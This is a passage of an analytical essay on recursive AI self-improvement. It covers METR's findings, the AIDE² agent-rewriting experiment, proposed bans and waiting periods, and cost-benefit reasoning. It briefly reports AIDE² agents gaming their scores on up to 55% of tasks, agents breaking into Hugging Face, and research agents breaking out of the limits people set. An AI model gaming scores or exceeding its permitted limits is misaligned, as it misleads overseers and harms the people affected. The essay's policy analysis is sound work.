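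Even if the figure of ten is wrong, Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's help to researchers must keep growing just to sustain the doubled rate of progress, because ideas get harder to find. If that rate lasts for several years without faster growth in staff or chips, AI's contribution must have grown throughout. That would be good evidence of a working feedback loop, even though progress would look steady from outside.

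People are still involved in the process of AI improving AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, chips, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is tentative, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it said it was not confident in the latest one. Forecasters had also underestimated the speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

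### Agents that rewrite research agents

A company-wide figure mixes the effects of AI with those of hiring, luck and new ideas, but a small experiment can isolate the effect of AI improving AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that Weco AI built to improve the code of an AI research agent.

The agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and which result it submits. AIDE² changes only the code. In the inner loop, the agent works on a set of machine learning and programming problems with a fixed dollar budget, so that no version of it can win by spending more. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system grades the new version on data withheld from the inner agent and keeps it only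 if it beats the best version so far.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original problems. It matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four. An earlier version did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

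The paper calls the process recursive because each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite. But the same human-designed agent did the rewriting throughout the run. AIDE² resembles the 2016 architecture search in this respect, and the run does not meet Luo and colleagues' strict definition of recursion.

The most direct test of compounding, a separate experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, was inconclusive. They put one of the discovered agents in the outer loop, and it produced accepted improvements. But the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much, so they could not clearly distinguish its performance as an improver from that of the human-designed agent.

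The timing of the seven improvements shows no sign of compounding either. The system accepted the first two within six proposals, and the other five took 79 more. Seven events are too few to prove much, and we would not expect the pace to rise when the improver is fixed. The language models, Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one, were also fixed. Better code can improve the results from a fixed model, but perhaps only up to a point, and a full loop would also have to improve the model.

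### The research that agents can't yet do

All the problems in AIDE² came with a score, but much of AI research has none, so someone has to decide which question is worth asking and whether the answer is any good. Cunningham and colleagues collect mixed evidence on such abilities. In one study they cite, AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. In another, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both the models' research taste and their execution of the work. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

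Such weaknesses would help explain why Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. In the growth model, this makes human judgment a scarce input, as chips are. If people must choose and check every project, S can't rise in step with A, no matter how fast the agents write code.

David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth over a long time, and that its supporters have given too little evidence for such an unusual claim. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to slow the whole process, and large increases in computing to bring much smaller increases in ability. The first amounts to a high β, and the second to an S that lags behind A.

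If METR's findings are right, progress at one company doubled without faster growth in training computing, so diminishing returns did not outweigh the gains that year. But Thorstad's argument is about growth that lasts through many rounds, and one year of doubled progress on checkable tasks falls far short of that. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model allows for an explosion, also think the available numbers are below the threshold for one. Their work and METR's are not fully independent evidence, because Cunningham works at METR.

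On present evidence, the clearest difference from AutoML is that the systems being improved can help with the next improvement. Anthropic's models speed up work on their successors, and the agents that AIDE² produced can rewrite agents, while a tuned image classifier could do neither. The success of AIDE² on unfamiliar tasks differs less from AutoML, since the recurrent cell from 2016 also helped Google's translation system.

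The evidence doesn't yet show that gains from research-capable models compound any more than AutoML's did, which is the difference that critics of the track-record argument stress most. Nobody has published a measurement in which a gain from one round made the next round's gain larger. People also still choose most of the goals and tests, as they did for AutoML. Defenders of the argument can fairly say that compounding is unproven, even though AI's contribution to AI research is now large enough to matter.

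### Faster progress and danger

The older programs gave so little trouble partly because their improvements did not lead to further improvements. If the gains from research-capable models compound, that reason for safety would not apply to them. Proof of compounding would still not show that these models are dangerous, since a system can improve very quickly and still be harmless, as AlphaGo Zero was.

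METR separated the two questions in a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. That threshold covers the speed of progress, not what the resulting models would do.

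Harm doesn't require compounding either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage without improving themselves or any other model.

In AIDE², the agents also gamed their scores less often as they improved. When Srikanth and colleagues tested them on a separate set of programming problems, the rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent, although nobody had selected for less gaming. An agent that games a third of its tasks is still unreliable, and the result covers one run on one kind of problem. But it counts against the assumption that self-improving agents must also become better at cheating.

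Faster progress does leave less time to put safeguards in place, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Suppose a company releases a new model each time its software doubles and needs four months to find and fix the faults in each one. In the case where λ was 0.75 and β was 0.5, the company has eight months to spare after fixing the first model. The eighth doubling takes about 3.6 months, so the next model arrives before the company has finished fixing the previous one. If AI speeds up the search for faults as much as the rest of the work, the company can still keep pace.

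## What the record implies for a ban on AI self-improvement

The track-record argument concludes that a ban on AI self-improvement is unwarranted because research-capable models will probably be safe. Whether that follows depends on the ban. People have proposed at least six restrictions since 2024, and most would still allow ordinary AutoML.

### What the proposals would restrict

The oldest proposal comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", but it allows self-improvement that a person approves and helps with.

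Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it more broadly, to include systems that only match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

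The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's capacity to modify its own functions as one of these characteristics. In the press release, Casar described another banned ability as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

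Representative Ro Khanna announced a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, later that month. It would outlaw recursive self-improvement and forbid models to alter, without human involvement, their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna has also defined self-improving AI more loosely. According to the news agency IANS, he called it "AI that can train itself" on television and said that nobody could build it yet. Two weeks earlier he had objected to AI able to "improve itself and exceed human capability that has us lose control" (The Tribune, 2026, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*).

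Bengio's proposal, described earlier, covers only "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement", as BOL News words it.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel credits the demand to Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief. The institute does not define what the limit would cover.

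On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that Anthropic exempts safety work and that Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the legal wait. His proposal would limit AI self-improvement rather than ban it, although he calls self-improvement with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

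### One ordinary search

Suppose a student wants a program that identifies birds in photographs. She lists ranges for nine hyperparameters and starts a Bayesian search in the evening. By morning it has trained 50 networks, and she keeps the best one. The table compares her search with two other cases. In one, a company's newest frontier model chooses the training settings for its successor, and engineers approve each large run. In the other, a frontier model plans, trains and deploys a more capable successor without any human involvement.

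| Proposal | The student's search | A frontier model helps engineers build its successor | A frontier model builds its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Sanders–Casar | Probably allowed | Paused until rules exist | Banned, by Casar's account |
| Khanna's planned bill | Probably allowed | Would need a licence | Banned until an agency approves |
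| Bengio | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Future of Life Institute | Depends on the definition | Probably limited | Limited |
| Amodei | Allowed | Delayed by 60 to 90 days | Delayed by at least 60 to 90 days |

The Beijing statement allows the student's search because she approved it and set its ranges. Even if the statement required her to approve each of the 50 networks, it would still allow the search, because the search improves a bird classifier and not itself.

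The Sanders–Casar entry is less certain because two of the phrases fit old AutoML fairly well. A program that learns from data modifies its own functions in the everyday sense, as Zoph and Le's 2016 controller did throughout its search. "AI to develop new AI instead of humans" nearly defines neural architecture search. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably doesn't mean to cover bird classifiers. But if the phrases became law without tighter definitions, officials would have to decide which systems they cover.

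The definition Khanna gave on television has the same problem. The student's program trains 50 networks while she sleeps, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so both could count as AI that trains itself. He can't have meant either one, since he said the technology didn't exist yet. His planned agency would also focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

What the Future of Life Institute's statement covers depends on the meaning of "recursive self-improvement." Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022 that it was already here, and his examples included neural architecture search. A limit based on his usage could well cover the student, but one based on Bengio's would not.

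Lawmakers can avoid most of this trouble by setting a threshold for computing costs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous systems, applies only to AI whose development used more than $100 million of computing. It also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The student would be exempt on both grounds. But a fixed threshold will exempt more capable models as software improves. If the computation needed for an equally able model falls to a third each year, a model that takes $100 million of computing today will take about $4 million in three years.

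A broader proposal than any in the table would ban research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that better algorithms could one day let people train very powerful AI on consumer hardware, where any ban would be much harder to enforce. Such a research ban might not cover the student, because she uses a published method, but it might have covered the 2012 papers on random search and Bayesian optimisation. AutoML's lack of accidents does not answer the argument, which is about what other people could later do with the algorithms and does not assume that tuning programs are dangerous.

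### Where the record counts and where it doesn't

AutoML's history is strong evidence against banning the student's search. Her program is the same kind of system as millions of earlier tuning jobs, and none of its options could hurt anyone. A ban would burden nearly everybody who trains a model and prevent almost no harm.

AutoML's history is very weak evidence about a model that builds its successor alone. Khanna and Amodei agree that AI can't yet do this, and BOL News reports that OpenAI has said it isn't happening. With no trials, the lack of accidents is compatible with any accident rate, and the rule of three gives no bound. AutoML's record could be useful evidence only if the systems were similar in the ways that affect safety, and the old programs' narrow scope is a good reason to doubt that.

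A company that uses a frontier model under supervision is between these cases. It has a record, but a short one, and each new model can do things that earlier models could not.

An opponent of a ban could still use the record to argue that restrictions tend to spread. A law aimed at autonomous successors might also cover ordinary tuning if its wording is loose or officials are cautious. Some of the phrases above make this a reasonable concern. It supports a clear exemption for ordinary tuning, but it isn't an argument against the rest of the ban.

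### Comparing the costs

Even if the models are probably safe, a ban may be worth its cost. Let p be the probability that, without a ban, AI that builds AI causes an irreversible catastrophe over some period. Let L be the size of that loss, e the share of the risk that a ban would remove, and C the cost of the ban, including the benefits people would miss. A ban has the lower expected cost if

e × p × L > C

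Suppose p is 1%, so the models are 99% likely to be safe. Suppose also that a ban would halve the risk but cause a loss of 1 unit, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. (These numbers are all invented.) The ban would then avoid an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 units and cause a loss of 1, so it is the better choice.

AutoML's record barely changes this. Suppose, as before, that the older tuning programs had a 95% chance of a clean record if research-capable models are dangerous, and a 100% chance if they are not. The record then lowers p from 1% to 0.95%, and the expected loss avoided falls from 5 units to 4.75. The decision would reverse only if the record brought p below 0.2%. Someone would have to believe that, if research-capable models are dangerous, the older programs had about an 80% chance of causing a disaster by now.

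Other changes reverse the result easily:

| Case | p | e | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | 5 | 1 | Ban |
| With AutoML's record | 0.95% | 50% | 4.75 | 1 | Ban |
| A costly ban | 1% | 50% | 5 | 10 | No ban |
| An ineffective ban | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | No ban |
| A ban on ordinary tuning only | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0005 | 1 | No ban |

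A ban could do great harm if it slowed AI research that leads to new medicines. Supporters of a temporary ban can reply that governments can lift it, while extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to treat an unnecessary ban differently from a failure to impose a necessary one, but some of the harm from a delay is also permanent, because patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved will have died.

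How much risk a ban would remove is at least as uncertain. Some critics of Bengio's proposal argued that governments would need ways to monitor AI training and computing infrastructure worldwide. Khanna wants a treaty with China that includes verification and monitoring of the leading laboratories, and Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify such a deal. *Why a research ban?* estimates that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". It gives no evidence for the figure, and the share of risk removed might be smaller, since the few who carried on might be the most reckless.

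A ban could even increase the risk. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams (2026). If a ban in one country gave the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, e would be negative and the ban would be a mistake even if it had few other downsides. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei believes, which would weaken the objection. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

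### What a waiting period would change

A waiting period restricts companies less than a ban because they can still use the new model for everything except improving AI. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison doesn't quite fit Burtsev's model of self-improvement, in which the reproduction number R measures whether the effects of an improvement grow or fade. A control rod lowers the reactor's R by absorbing neutrons, while a waiting period mainly lengthens each round of improvement.

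Take R = 1.2, the earlier example of a process just above the threshold. An effect then takes at least 3.8 rounds to double, since ln 2 / ln 1.2 is about 3.8. If the wait were the only delay in each round, the shortest doubling times would be:

- with Anthropic's 14 days, 53 days
- with 60 days, 228 days
- with 90 days, 342 days.

Real rounds also include training and testing, so they would take longer. The longer wait would give people much more time to study each model, but the effects would still grow. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly calls the proposed periods "too fast" and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

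How much a company loses by waiting depends on who else has to wait. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its position. If a law made all the leading American companies wait, none would lose much ground to the others, but they could lose some to Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

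### Who has to prove what

Nobody can measure p or e for a system that does not exist yet, so much of the debate is about what to do without good estimates. One view is that people should be free to build something unless there is evidence that it does harm. The other is that the builders of a technology that could be dangerous must show it is safe before building it.

Most software falls under the first rule. Students don't need permission to tune a classifier, and if builders had needed a long safety record before running the first AutoML program in 1989, they could never have started that record. House Speaker Mike Johnson hopes any guardrails will be voluntary, and has said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to understand it. President Trump argues that the companies will be careful because their survival is at stake. Common Dreams reported both men's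 remarks in September.

Trump's point has some force, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $50 trillion of damage (again, invented figures). The expected damage is $500 billion, of which the company bears at most $10 billion. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful, even if its managers are sensible. Johnson's argument also has a problem, because several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

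Evidence of harm may also come too late. A tuning program's first accident would probably be small, and people could fix the fault, but if a system builds more capable successors on its own, the first clear evidence of harm might be a catastrophe. Khanna argues for acting before anyone can build such a system: "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it."

Casar's bill would put the burden on AI developers by requiring them to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. He said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is too sweeping, since most software companies work that way, but aircraft makers and drug companies do need approval first.

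Anthropic has publicly moved in the same direction. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes transparency alone as "no longer sufficient". Amodei's November proposals include safety tests by independent evaluators and government power to block unsafe models. But Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal organisation LawAI, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited that power to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. That limit would put most of the burden of proof on the government.

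Putting the burden of proof on builders works only if there is a test they can pass or fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. If regulators responded by demanding proof that nobody can supply, the requirement would amount to a ban.

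Giving officials so much power is also risky. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the regulators. He adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies keep out competitors. Both risks are real and belong in C, whichever side has to prove its case.

Both rules allow the student's search, because nobody has evidence that searches like hers do serious harm, and she can show that hers is safe by listing everything it can choose. The rules give different results for the new systems, and AutoML's record can't settle which result is right. A defender can cite the record as an absence of harm from AI that improves AI, but a builder can't use it to show that a particular research-capable model is safe.

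### When tiny probabilities justify anything

With a large enough L, the formula above could justify banning almost anything. Suppose somebody claims that the student's search for a way to sort bird photographs has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity, and sets L, the loss, at a trillion units. A ban that halved the risk would avoid an expected loss of 500 units, so the formula would favour stopping her.

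One reply is that somebody could just as easily claim a one in a billion chance that the search leads to a discovery that saves humanity. No evidence supports either figure, and if they are equal they cancel out. Such claims therefore give no reason to ban the search or to protect it.

Some small probabilities still deserve attention. Aviation authorities limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, and few passengers would want them to drop that limit because the number is so small. Engineers can justify their estimates because they know how an aircraft can fail and can test its parts. By contrast, nobody has described how choosing nine hyperparameters could end humanity. Research-capable agents have a more plausible route to harm, because some have already broken out of the limits people set for them, although many further steps would be needed to cause a catastrophe.

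Many supporters of a ban also deny that the probability is tiny. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path. He was endorsing the Sanders–Casar bill, so his view is hardly a fair sample of opinion in the field. But the objection about tiny probabilities does not apply to his view, so someone who disagrees with him has to argue that his estimate is too high.

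The objection is much stronger against a supporter who answers every piece of reassuring evidence by raising L, the possible loss. In the starting case, L is 1,000 units and the ban stops being worthwhile once p falls below 0.2%. Raising L to 10,000 lowers the cut-off to 0.02%, and if the supporter keeps raising L, no evidence of safety will ever be enough. Both sides can guard against this by agreeing on L, or at least on a range for it, before they argue about p.
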